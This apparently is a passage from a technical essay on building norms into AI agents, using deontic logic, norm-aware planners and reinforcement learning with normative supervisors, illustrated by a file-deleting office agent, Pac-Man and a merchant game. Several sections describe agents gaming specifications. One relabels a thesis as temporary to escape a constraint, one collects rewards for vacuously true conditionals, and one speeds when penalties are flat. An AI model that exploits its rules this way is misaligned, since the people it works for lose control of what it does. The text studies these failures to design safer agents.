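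The method takes the weights as inputs, and the system's designer specifies the norms. For an office agent, the designer might be a software company that knows nothing about the office's lawsuits. The people who do know about them would struggle to say whether a legal hold is worth five thesis chapters or fifty. It would probably be easier to show them pairs of cases, ask which outcome is worse, and choose weights that fit their answers. The designer of an agent that learns by reward faces the same difficulty when turning priorities into penalties.

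### Chisholm's puzzle

After violating a norm, an agent needs to know what it ought to do now, which may include things it would not otherwise have had to do. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent even a simple case of this. In the usual version, a person ought to go and help the neighbours but doesn't go. The person also ought to tell the neighbours about the visit if it is going to happen, but if the person doesn't go, they ought not to say they are coming.

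Here is an office version, in which *d* means that the agent deletes a colleague's thesis and *t* means that it tells the owner it has done so:

1. The agent ought not to delete the thesis: O¬*d*.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent doesn't delete the thesis, it doesn't say that it did: O(¬*d* → ¬*t*).
3. If the agent deletes the thesis, it ought to tell the owner: *d* → O*t*.
4. The agent deletes the thesis: *d*.

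These statements are compatible, and none of them follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 give O¬*t*, while 3 and 4 give O*t*. The logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so this is a contradiction.

Rewriting either conditional avoids the contradiction, but only by making that norm redundant. If we write statement 3 as O(*d* → *t*), it already follows from statement 1. So does O(*d* → *q*) for any *q*, including an obligation to delete the backups if the agent deletes the thesis. If we write statement 2 as ¬*d* → O¬*t*, it follows from statement 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

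The contradiction depends on two kinds of inference. Factual detachment combines a conditional obligation with a fact, as with statements 3 and 4. Deontic detachment combines a conditional obligation with another obligation, as with 1 and 2. Many solutions separate the two kinds of inference, while others index obligations by time or use an operator O(*t*/*d*), meaning that *t* is obligatory given *d*. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues for a simpler approach that treats each obligation as a constraint on possible worlds rather than as a premise for further conclusions.

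Defeasible deontic logic handles the case without special machinery:

```
n1:   colleagues            ⇒O  ¬delete
r1:   ¬delete               ⇒O  ¬tell
n5a:  O(¬delete), delete    ⇒O   tell
```

After the agent deletes the thesis, n1 still gives the prohibition, because a fact can't defeat an obligation. The reasoner discards r1, whose condition is false. Both conditions of n5a hold, so the agent must tell the owner.

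Some systems drop the original duty after a violation. Piazza and Sabatini require obligations to be consistent with the facts. In one of their examples, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. The duty to review holds when the reasoner assumes nothing about what she did. Once it assumes that she didn't review it, only the second duty remains. Dropping the original duty makes some sense for choosing the next action, since an agent that has deleted the thesis can no longer avoid deleting it. But an auditor needs the original duty to establish that there was a violation, and n5a applies only if that duty is still in force.

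### Exceptions and violations

Deleting a temporary file under n2 and deleting a thesis in breach of n1 both go against the general rule, but only deleting the thesis is wrong. The agent must then restore the thesis and tell its owner, though the deletion was still wrong even if it does both. Deleting the temporary file creates no obligations.

Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a set of rules for holiday cottages. There must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. Being by the sea is an exception, so a fence there can be any colour. Painting the fence white is a duty that follows from a violation. If a programmer wrote it as an exception ("there may be a fence if it is white"), owners could put up white fences everywhere. The same mistake with n5 would let the agent delete any file it could restore. (A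 genuine exception also creates a risk if the agent can bring it about on purpose, for instance by marking a thesis as temporary.)

Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, gives a test that software could run on a norm base. A specific obligation overrides a general one only if three things are true:

- The obligations are incompatible.
- The condition of the specific obligation implies that of the general one, but not the reverse.
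- The condition of the specific obligation is compatible with obeying the general one.

Suppose the office adds that if the agent deletes a colleague's file, it must do so recoverably. This rule has a narrower condition than n1 and conflicts with it, because deleting recoverably is still deleting. But the agent cannot meet that condition, deleting the file, while obeying n1, so the rule does not override n1 and the deletion remains a violation. If the office instead requires the agent to delete a colleague's file when the owner asks, the agent could receive such a request and still obey n1. That rule passes the test and counts as an exception.

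Weights blur this distinction. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving a specific norm a higher weight than the general norm it should override. If the ban on deletion has weight 1 and the duty to act on an owner's request has weight 2, the agent correctly deletes the file on request, but it still incurs a penalty of 1, as though it had done something slightly wrong. A designer who wants no penalty has to write the exception into the condition of the ban. Weights work better for duties that follow a violation, because whatever the weights are, deleting a file and failing to restore it brings a larger penalty than deleting and restoring it.

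Real laws contain such duties too. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20, which requires corrective action when an AI system violates the Act's requirements. The duty can also fall on someone other than the violator. If a notified body, an organisation that assesses AI systems, violates its obligations, the authority that oversees it may have to act. An office may need to write n5 this way if only the IT department can restore files from backup.

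### Compensation chains

Governatori and colleagues can write a duty and its fallbacks as one rule, using the sign ⊗:

```
n1:  colleagues  ⇒O  ¬delete ⊗ restore ⊗ recreate
```

The agent must not delete a colleague's file. If it does, it must restore the file, and if it fails to do that, it must recreate the contents as well as it can. The reasoner moves along the chain only when the current duty is in force and the agent has violated it:

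| Case | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary file, not deleted | Not delete it |
| Ordinary file, deleted | Restore it |
| Ordinary file, deleted, and the agent has failed to restore it | Recreate it |
| Temporary file, deleted | Nothing |

For the temporary file, n2 blocks the prohibition, so there is no violation and the reasoner never reaches `restore`. The norm writer doesn't have to repeat the exception for each fallback, which would be easy to forget in a long norm base.

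A chain suits duties that replace one another, but the duty to tell the owner applies alongside another duty, so it needs its own rule, such as n5a. An agent could also misread the chain as a choice between options. "Don't delete, or else restore" doesn't permit the agent to delete and then restore, but a planner that checks only whether the agent has discharged its latest duty would treat that as permitted.

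### Why temporal logic struggles with these duties

Researchers already use linear temporal logic to keep learning agents safe, so it would be convenient to write norms in it too. Its formulas describe sequences of states, with operators such as G ("always") and X ("in the next state"). Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni tried two ways of writing norms in this logic in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

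The more ambitious way is to find a formula that means "*p* is obligatory" and is true of exactly the sequences that comply. They prove that this is impossible if even one sequence complies with an obligation. The formula's negation would mean "*p* is not obligatory", which no sequence can violate, so the negation would be true of every sequence. A sequence that complied with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true.

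The other way is to describe the sequences that contain no violation. For "*p* is obligatory when *q*", the formula is G(*q* → *p*). This works for single obligations. To handle exceptions, an algorithm can run a defeasible logic prover on every possible combination of facts and ban those that violate a norm. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

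Duties that follow a violation are harder to handle. Neufeld and colleagues define two standards of compliance. Full compliance allows no violations, so n5 never applies, and adding it to the formula changes nothing. The formula does not distinguish an agent that deletes a thesis and restores it from one that deletes it and says nothing. Weak compliance allows a violation if the agent then fulfils the resulting duty. n1 then usually has no effect, and the agent may delete files freely as long as it restores them.

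The difficulty arises because a formula divides sequences into only two groups, while n1 and n5 require at least three. Keeping the thesis is best, deleting and restoring it is worse, and deleting it without restoring it is worst.

Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated this in a game where a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and takes them to market. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must negotiate with the bandits there by handing over its goods. It has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market. Later it can choose between a safe route and a more rewarding one through a second dangerous area.

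With the formula for full compliance, the merchant could never leave home. With weak compliance, its best route went through both dangerous areas. When a normative supervisor used defeasible deontic logic to check each action, the merchant behaved as intended, accepting danger only where it was unavoidable and then negotiating. This was a small game without randomness, and Neufeld and colleagues chose the routes for the temporal formulas by hand because the software for enforcing them was unfinished. Still, the two failures follow from their proofs and don't depend on the details of the game.

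### Ranking situations by how good and how normal they are

Another family of logics ranks situations from better to worse. An obligation holds under a condition if the agent fulfils it in all the best situations where the condition is true. These logics handle violations well. If an agent has deleted a thesis, for example, the best situations still open to it are those in which it restores the thesis, so it ought to restore it. But Horty pointed out that these logics handle exceptions badly.

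Suppose the agent must not delete a colleague's file, but must delete it if the owner asks. In the best situations overall, the agent deletes nothing, but in the best situations with a request, it deletes the file. So no situation with a request can be among the best overall, and the logic implies that owners ought not to ask. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. Some later systems avoid it but lose the general ban, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent has violated that ban.

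Parent's solution is to rank situations twice, by how normal they are and by which obligations the agent violates in them. Say that owners don't normally ask:

| Situation | Normal? | Obligation violated |
|---|---|---|
| No request, file kept | Yes | None |
| No request, file deleted | Yes | The ban on deletion |
| Request, file deleted | No | None, because the request overrides the ban |
| Request, file kept | No | The duty to delete on request |

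An obligation holds if the most normal situations that fulfil it are better than the most normal ones that don't. For the general ban, these are the two situations without a request. Keeping the file is better, so the ban holds. It does not follow that owners have a duty not to ask, because the best situation with a request contains no violation and is therefore as good as the best one without a request.

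The semantics also distinguishes the three levels of violation that a temporal formula could not. If the office requires deletions to be recoverable, keeping the file violates no obligation, deleting it recoverably without a request violates one, and deleting it permanently without a request violates two.

In return, the office has to maintain a second list, which states what is normal. Parent's guarantee that a general ban survives requires such a statement for every obligation that overrides the ban. In an office where owners ask for deletions every day, "owners don't normally ask" is false. Without that statement, all four situations are equally normal, deleting on request is as good as keeping the file, and the general ban disappears. Parent describes such statements as fixing a default context, so the office could keep this one as a convention even though it describes the office poorly.

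## Building the norms into an agent that plans

A norm base gives a verdict on one act at a time, but freeing 50 GB takes a sequence of acts. A planner searches for such a sequence. It works from a description of the current state, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. A designer can connect norms to this search in three ways:

| Use of the norms | What happens in the search | Effect on the shared-disk agent |
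|---|---|---|
| Generating goals | An obligation adds a goal | Because of n4, the agent deletes expired data even when nobody needs space |
| Filtering plans | The planner rejects plans that breach a prohibition | Because of n1, the agent spares colleagues' files, and may find no plan at all |
| Pricing plans | Each breach adds to a plan's cost | The agent deletes a colleague's file if every other plan costs more |

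### Constraints that override the order

Weld and Etzioni dealt with their file-deleting robot by filtering its plans. The designer gives the planner constraints such as this one:

```
dont-disturb( written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

The formula in brackets means that *f* is on a backup tape or still exists as a file. If this is true of a file at the start, it must remain true after every action in the plan. The agent doesn't have to fix violations that existed before the plan began. For example, a constraint that keeps a user's files private doesn't require the agent to hide a file that everybody can already read.

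No set of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. The constraints can represent n1 and n3, but for the same reason they cannot represent n4, which requires the agent to change something.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would make the constraint false. Deleting `paper.tex` breaks the constraint above if the file isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

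- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that matters.
- Confront: the effect occurs only in some circumstances, so the planner adds a step to prevent them. If emptying the bin would delete a thesis, the agent takes the thesis out first.
- Evade: the planner makes another part of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

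Since `paper.tex` exists and the deletion is unconditional, the planner must either archive the file or refuse to delete it. An agent with this constraint is more useful than one with an absolute ban, because it looks for a safe way to do the job before giving up. The check also takes little computation, which grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to a numerical measure of harm because the planner can stop at the first acceptable plan, while finding the best plan may require examining all of them.

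Evasion becomes dangerous when a constraint contains an exception such as n2. Suppose the designer requires every colleague's file either to exist or to be temporary. A planner that can move files into the temporary folder could satisfy this constraint by moving a thesis there and then deleting it. The designer therefore has to specify which parts of a constraint the planner may make true, so that it can satisfy the constraint by backing up a file but not by relabelling it.

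If the agent can carry out an order only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, it must refuse the order. Weld and Etzioni's other kind of constraint, restore, is weaker. Under `restore(compressed(f))`, the agent may uncompress a file while it works but should compress it again before it finishes. If it can carry out the order only by leaving the file uncompressed, it still carries out the order. Weld and Etzioni treat dont-disturb constraints as matters of safety and restore constraints as matters of tidiness, which they think a direct order should outweigh.

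The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness, and then adds clean-up steps, abandoning any it can't achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess. Suppose the agent could free the space either by moving recordings to an archive or by converting them to a lower quality. If the planner chooses conversion in the first phase, it can't restore the quality in the second, a problem that moving the recordings would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this in the cases they studied, partly because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible. Letting the planner reconsider the first phase would fix the problem but could lead to an exhaustive search.

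Weld and Etzioni also considered extending the constraints to other people's actions. The agent would then try to stop anyone from deleting a protected file, and would tidy up after everyone, perhaps while they were still working. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying". The agent might also neglect its work to watch for dangers. These are good reasons to limit n1 to the agent's own deletions.

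All of this assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has predictable effects, all listed in its description. The second assumption doesn't hold for a shared disk, because others can change its contents.

### Obligations among beliefs, intentions and desires

Many designs describe an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, which are the courses of action it has already committed to. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations. In BOID, each of the four components is a set of default rules. The program starts with the agent's observations and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict anything already accepted. A rule that applies early can therefore block a later one.

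The order of the components determines what type of agent it is. Take an office agent with these rules:

- Intention: free some space.
- Desire: if freeing space, delete the thesis, which is the quickest way.
- Obligation (n1): if a colleague owns the thesis, don't delete it.
- Belief: if the agent is freeing space without deleting the thesis, it will have to compress its own files.

| Step | Social agent (obligations before desires) | Selfish agent (desires before obligations) |
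|---|---|---|
| Observation | A colleague owns the thesis | A colleague owns the thesis |
| Intention | Free some space | Free some space |
| Next component | Obligation: don't delete the thesis | Desire: delete the thesis |
| Beliefs again | Compress its own files | Nothing new |
| Last component | The obligation blocks the desire | The desire blocks the obligation |

Broersen and colleagues' own example is similar. An agent intends to go to a conference, and somebody has booked an expensive flight. The agent ought to keep costs down but wants a good hotel. The social agent chooses a cheap hotel, and the selfish agent chooses a better one.

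Both agents in the table apply intentions before obligations. This keeps an agent from constantly changing its plans, but it is risky for background norms. Suppose the agent decides on Monday to delete an old export, and the legal department puts the file under hold on Tuesday. The intention applies first and blocks n3, so even the "social" agent deletes the file unless it reconsiders. Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that social agents can violate obligations in this way. A designer who wants background norms to bind the agent should choose an order with obligations directly after beliefs. (Beliefs should come first in any case, because an agent that puts its desires before its beliefs engages in wishful thinking.)

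After each new conclusion, the program returns to the components it has already used, so the agent can work out the consequences of an act before committing to it. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he is going to break his promise to him. Bob's task may be trivial, but Al could lose his reputation if he fails to warn him. Al therefore has to consider the duty to tell Bob as well as the two promises. In the office, an agent that anticipates n5 knows before deleting a thesis that it would then have to restore the file, which it may not be able to do.

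The order of components doesn't settle conflicts within one component, such as the one between n1 and n4. One version of the prototype resolves them by the order of the rules in the program, which is a poor basis for decisions such as whether somebody keeps a file. An agent could instead compute several extensions and choose one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose, including at random, and leave the problem for further research.

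Governatori and Rotolo (2007), in *BIO Logical Agents*, whose journal version appeared in 2008, rebuilt these agent types in defeasible logic. They concluded that the notion of a social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. A later system by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, keeps the computation linear. Its rules list acceptable outcomes in order of preference:

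```
space_needed  ⇒OUT  delete_exports ⊙ compress ⊙ ask_owners
```

The agent discards outcomes that it believes are impossible or knows are forbidden, then commits to the best one left. In one example, Alice would most like to visit John, but he is confined to his home and the law forbids visits, so she visits her parents instead. This approach suits the office well because an agent prohibited from deleting the exports can move to its next option instead of ending the task, although somebody still has to think of the options.

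In Kollingbaum and Norman's *NoA* (2003), obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. They tested the design on automated business transactions, where an agent has to carry out contracts correctly. Such an agent could delete expired data without waiting for an instruction, which makes n4 effective but also makes mistakes in it more dangerous. If the retention schedule contained a wrong date, an agent that only filters its plans would do nothing until somebody needed space, while one that generates goals from obligations would start deleting files at once.

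### Pricing violations

Sometimes an agent has good reason to break a norm. In 2012, Alechina, Dastani and Logan described agents that consider their goals, norms and possible sanctions before choosing a plan, and that may accept a sanction if the goal is worth it. For an agent in an office, the designer can assign a penalty to each violation, so no outside authority needs to impose a sanction.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, built such a planner with answer set programming, in which each answer set describes a plan. They write the norms in AOPL-P, an extension of a policy language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008. In this language, the office norms could be:

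```
n1(F): normally ¬permitted(delete(F))  if colleagues(F)
n2(F): normally  permitted(delete(F))  if temporary(F)
n3(F):          ¬permitted(delete(F))  if held(F)
n4(F): normally  obl(delete(F))        if expired(F)

prefer(n2(F), n1(F))

penalty(n1(F), 2)
penalty(n3(F), 50)
penalty(n4(F), 1)
```

The word "normally" marks a rule as defeasible, and `prefer` determines which defeasible rule prevails. A rule without "normally" is strict and overrides any defeasible rule it conflicts with, so n3 overrides n2 automatically. The agent can still violate a strict rule if it accepts the penalty.

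A translator turns the policy into an answer set program. At each step of a plan, the program adds a penalty if the agent does something that an applicable rule doesn't permit, does something it has a duty not to do, or fails to do something it has a duty to do. For each penalty, the program records the rule, the number of points and the step, so an auditor can trace the plan's total. An act that no rule mentions, such as moving a colleague's recordings to a public file host, adds no penalty.

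Because the program adds penalties at every step, the length of a plan can affect how the agent resolves a conflict. With the numbers above, deleting a colleague's expired file adds 2 points once, while keeping it adds 1 point per step. The agent therefore keeps the file in a one-step plan but deletes it in a five-step plan, where keeping it would add 5 points. Nobody in the office would have intended this difference. For a duty like n4, the designer could avoid the problem by adding the penalty only once, at the end of the plan.

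In non-emergency mode, the planner chooses the plan with the lowest penalty and breaks ties by time. In emergency mode, it chooses the fastest plan and breaks ties by penalty. For one trip across a simulated city, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, partly for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. The non-emergency plan took 67 units, incurred no penalty points and included a stop for a school bus.

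In emergency mode, saving a single unit of time outweighs any number of penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan therefore exclude some violations. They give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of 50 and reject any plan that incurs it. In one emergency test, the car stopped for pedestrians, but only after driving towards them at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. The exclusion didn't cover speeding, and driving at 65 mph would have scored the same, because the model gives every speed above 55 mph the same travel time and every speed at least 20 mph over the limit the same penalty. An office that excluded only violations of n3 would have a similar problem with theses during an emergency.

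For the shared disk, a third option they describe seems better. The designer sets a time limit, and the planner finds the plan with the lowest penalty that meets it. The agent could then free 50 GB by six o'clock with as few violations as possible.

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose "Risky" mode ignored norms and chose the shortest plan. They used two small test domains. In one, an agent crosses a building with nine rooms, some locked, contaminated or on fire. In the other, a car drives between 14 locations under 11 policy statements.

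| Test | New planner | Earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Under 0.5 seconds | 2.3 to 3.4 seconds |
| Traffic, six possible speeds | 3.6 to 5.5 seconds | 0.6 to 1.8 seconds |
| Traffic, eleven possible speeds | 12.6 to 18.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.2 seconds |

The new planner took longer to plan in traffic because it did more computation to choose speeds. The earlier planner could choose to drive at 5 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, because it counted steps and ignored how long they took. When Tummala and Inclezan made the new planner skip rules about actions that the car couldn't physically perform at a given step, planning times fell to between 2.6 and 3.4 seconds with six possible speeds and between 4.5 and 6 seconds with eleven.

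The new planner's plans in the traffic tests had at most six steps, so these times are weak evidence of how long planning would take for a disk with 200,000 files. An office could make the problem smaller by first using defeasible deontic logic to find the files the agent may delete, and then planning with only those. It would need to assign penalties to violations only if deleting these files didn't free enough space.

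The planner is guaranteed to find the best plan only if the policy gives exactly one answer set in every state. If the office forgot to state that n2 prevails over n1, the policy would give two answer sets for a colleague's temporary file. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a flaw in the policy and leave handling it for future work, but software can check policies written in their language for these flaws before the agent starts planning.

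### A proved permission as a precondition

Olson and colleagues filter plans with a simpler method. SocialBot uses a hierarchical planner, which stores recipes for tasks and checks a recipe's preconditions before following it. They make permission one of the preconditions. An office recipe could be:

```
task:           free space using file f
preconditions:  f is large
                permissible(delete f)
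steps:          delete f, then record the deletion
```

The recipe stays the same when the norms change. If a colleague tells the agent in the morning to leave her drafts alone, then that afternoon the agent can't prove it has permission, so it doesn't apply the recipe to those files. A programmer can add this permission check to an existing planner without changing how it searches.

But the check covers only the acts that the recipe's author thought to include. If the recipe also emptied the bin, the agent would empty it without checking whether it may, and if a recipe had no such precondition, the agent would check none of its actions. A second check in the software that carries out the actions is safer, because it covers every action, whichever recipe it came from.

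A refusal can also reveal information. When somebody asks what Karli likes, SocialBot first looks for a preference and then checks whether it may share it. It answers "I don't know" if it finds nothing and "Sorry I can't say" if it lacks permission. The person can infer from the second answer that Karli has stated a preference, and she may have wanted to keep that fact private too. Giving the same answer in both cases would prevent this, but SocialBot would then be vague even when it had no preference to hide.

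### How planning with norms fails

The easiest failure to notice is when the agent finds no plan. This may be the right result, as when every large file is under legal hold, or it may mean that somebody forgot an exception. The planner's output often doesn't show which. An answer set solver may report only that no answer set exists, and Weld and Etzioni warn that their planner might search forever. A designer should set a time limit and then have the planner try again, dropping one constraint at a time. The agent could then report that it could free 50 GB if it were allowed to delete last year's exports, and somebody with authority could decide whether to allow it.

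Checking norms too late is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose the agent has to take a database offline before it can delete an old export. If it checks n3 only when it reaches the deletion, it may find that the export is under hold after it has already interrupted everyone's work. Checking the whole plan at the start avoids this, but the legal department could still impose a hold while the agent is working, so the agent should check again just before any irreversible step. Checking only the final state is worse, because an agent could put a thesis on a public website for ten minutes, then remove it, and still leave the disk as the norms require.

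The most serious failures come from effects that the action descriptions omit. A planner can't detect that an action breaches n1 if nobody has recorded that the action deletes files. For example, a compression program might delete the original after making a smaller copy, while its description mentions only the copy. Weld and Etzioni's planner needs a complete list of effects for every action. The action languages that AOPL policies build on can reduce this work by deriving indirect effects from general laws, such as the law that deleting a folder deletes everything in it, but somebody still has to know the law. The problem is harder when an agent writes its own scripts, because nobody has described their effects in advance.

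As a safeguard, the agent can compare the disk's contents with the planner's prediction after every step. If a file has unexpectedly disappeared, the agent should stop before repeating the action on another 400 folders.

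## Building the norms into an agent that learns by reward

A planner can avoid only the effects that somebody has described to it. An agent that uses reinforcement learning finds out what its actions do by trying them. In each state it takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which is negative for a penalty) and arrives in a new state. After many attempts it settles on a policy, which assigns an action to each state. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves this estimate towards:

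```
reward just received  +  γ × (highest Q value in the new state)
```

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points ten steps away counts as about 35. If a designer rewards the office agent for every gigabyte it frees, the agent will learn to delete the largest files first, because the reward doesn't depend on who owns them.

A designer can add norms to an agent that learns by reward either by filtering its actions after it has learned or by penalising violations while it is learning.

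### Filtering the actions of a trained agent

Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor in 2021 and tested it at length in 2022, and much of the later work builds on it. The supervisor is a separate module that sits between the agent's view of the world and its choice of action. At every step, the following happens:

1. The supervisor translates the current state into facts and combines them with the norm base to form a defeasible theory.
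2. It runs the theorem prover SPINdle on the theory.
3. It removes every action that the theory proves forbidden.
4. The agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest Q value.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor passes on the "lesser evil" instead.

To find the lesser evil, the supervisor assumes in turn that each action is obligatory. It counts the norms that apply under that assumption, subtracts the number that the assumption defeats, and recommends the action with the highest score. In Pac-Man this took 45.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.1 milliseconds for an ordinary check.

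The score can account for duties that follow a violation. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a position where every option risked eating a ghost, the supervisor then recommended only stopping. But the score counts norms without weighing them. An office agent using it would breach n3 alone rather than two minor housekeeping rules, which is the wrong choice if n3 protects evidence in a lawsuit.

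### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. A ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the game. If Pac-Man eats one of the special power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent for 250 games, in which it learned to hunt scared ghosts, and then tested it for 1,000 games under each set of norms:

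| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| "Vegan": eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| "Vegetarian": eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, and avoid dangerous cells | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| "Cautious": vegan, and keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
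| "Over-cautious": vegan, and keep out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vegan ban cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected the number of wins. The average score fell by about 400 points, about 340 of them because the agent ate fewer ghosts. An earlier system by Noothigattu and colleagues, which learned the ban instead of receiving it as a rule, averaged 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games. The supervisor therefore did about as well, and it could also output the reasons for its decisions.

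Neufeld and colleagues proved that, under the vegan ban, only two kinds of position leave Pac-Man without a permitted action. In one, scared ghosts block both ways out of a corridor or corner. In the other, a single ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. According to the supervisor's logs, nearly all the violations happened in the first kind of position. The supervisor worked correctly in these positions, but it did nothing to keep Pac-Man from entering them.

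The cautious norms show how much harm this lack of foresight can do. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, so in theory it could have obeyed the norms and won. But its policy still treated the cells with power pellets like any others. When the supervisor blocked a move into one, the second-best action was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could then stand beside the forbidden cell until a ghost caught it. The ban also created four new dead ends. The over-cautious norms contained a deliberate drafting mistake, because they forbade areas with food that Pac-Man had to eat to win.

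### A case that no norm covered

The most useful result for anyone writing a norm base came from a preliminary test of the vegetarian norms, with less training and only 100 games. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost even though a harmless action was available, and the log showed that the supervisor had detected no violation. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game made the ghost scared as soon as Pac-Man moved, then determined which of them ate the other. The ghost wasn't yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move didn't count as eating it.

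Neufeld and colleagues added constitutive norms that defined certain cells as dangerous and a norm against entering them while a ghost was near. In another 100 games with these norms, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. This is weak evidence that the new norm was needed, because the better-trained agent ate none in 1,000 games without it. The experiment gives better support for keeping logs and for testing with a badly trained agent, which gets into odd positions more often.

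A filter also doesn't change the agent's rewards. In one test, eating a ghost lifted the vegan ban for the rest of the game. Pac-Man violated the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards influenced what the agent learned, so it got trapped more often. They suggested connecting the norms to the learning itself.

### Using the prover to train the agent

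*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the supervisor to penalize the agent during training. The agent may take any action, but it receives a penalty if the prover finds that the action was forbidden. The agent learns two Q values for each action, one for its task and one for the norms. In one version, it keeps only the actions with the best norm value, then picks the best of these for the task. The size of the penalty doesn't matter in that version, because doubling it doubles every norm value and leaves their order unchanged.

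An agent that learns with penalties for breaking norms can anticipate violations. For example, a self-driving car might plan a route that includes a private road it may not use. A filter stops the car only when it reaches the road, and if the street leading there is one-way, the car must break one rule or another. A car that had learned with penalties would have taken a different route from the start.

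However, a single fixed penalty makes all violations equally bad. Neufeld (2024) demonstrated this problem in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, using the merchant game, in which a merchant that enters a dangerous area must hand its goods to the bandits. When the only way forward led through a dangerous area, the merchant fought, because it would receive the penalty anyway and fighting let it keep its goods.

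Neufeld's solution is violation counting. The agent chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions that lead to the fewest expected steps with a violation, counting later steps for less.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, it takes the best action for its task.

With this change the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. On another map, avoiding the second area would have forced it through two more, so it chose to enter. That choice led to fewer violations overall, but people in an office might object to an agent that deletes one colleague's thesis because it predicts that it would otherwise delete two. A supervisor that filters each action would never allow one violation to prevent later ones while a permitted action was available.

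Neufeld also had to change how the supervisor detects violations. The earlier version looked for prohibitions on particular actions, so somebody had to write constitutive norms in reverse, as with the rule that a ban on deleting implies a ban on binning. This doesn't work for duties that the agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose n5 requires the office agent to tell an owner about a deletion, and both sending an email and leaving a note count as telling. The reversed norms make both actions obligatory, and an agent that can do only one thing at a time can't comply. The new version adds the action to the facts and works out what it counts as. It then reports a violation if something is obligatory and the theory can't prove that it has happened, so either the email or the note is enough.

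Running a prover at every step of training is slow, so Neufeld also precomputed a table of the number of violations for each action under every combination of relevant facts. The table took about half a second to build and cut the time for 3,000 training games from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. But the table doubles in size with every added fact, so 20 facts give about a million combinations for each action.

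### Restraining bolts, and why rewarding compliance backfires

A second line of work does not use the prover. In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each requirement as a formula in temporal logic and attaches a reward to it. This works for many safety requirements, but most norms are conditional, and a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a norm that cars must stop when pedestrians are waiting at a crossing. A car rewarded whenever this conditional is true collects rewards on an empty road, and it collects more the longer the trip takes.

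One might hope to fix this by choosing the reward carefully, but Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), constructed a case where no reward works. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for delivering it to the market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives *r* points for every step in which it doesn't violate the norm. Three policies are of interest: leaving the tree alone and delivering only ore, taking the wood as well, or staying in a dangerous area and repeatedly failing to escape from bandits. With γ = 0.9, their values give two conditions:

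- The merchant leaves the tree alone only if *r* is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.
- It prefers finishing the trip to staying with the bandits only if *r* is less than about 60.

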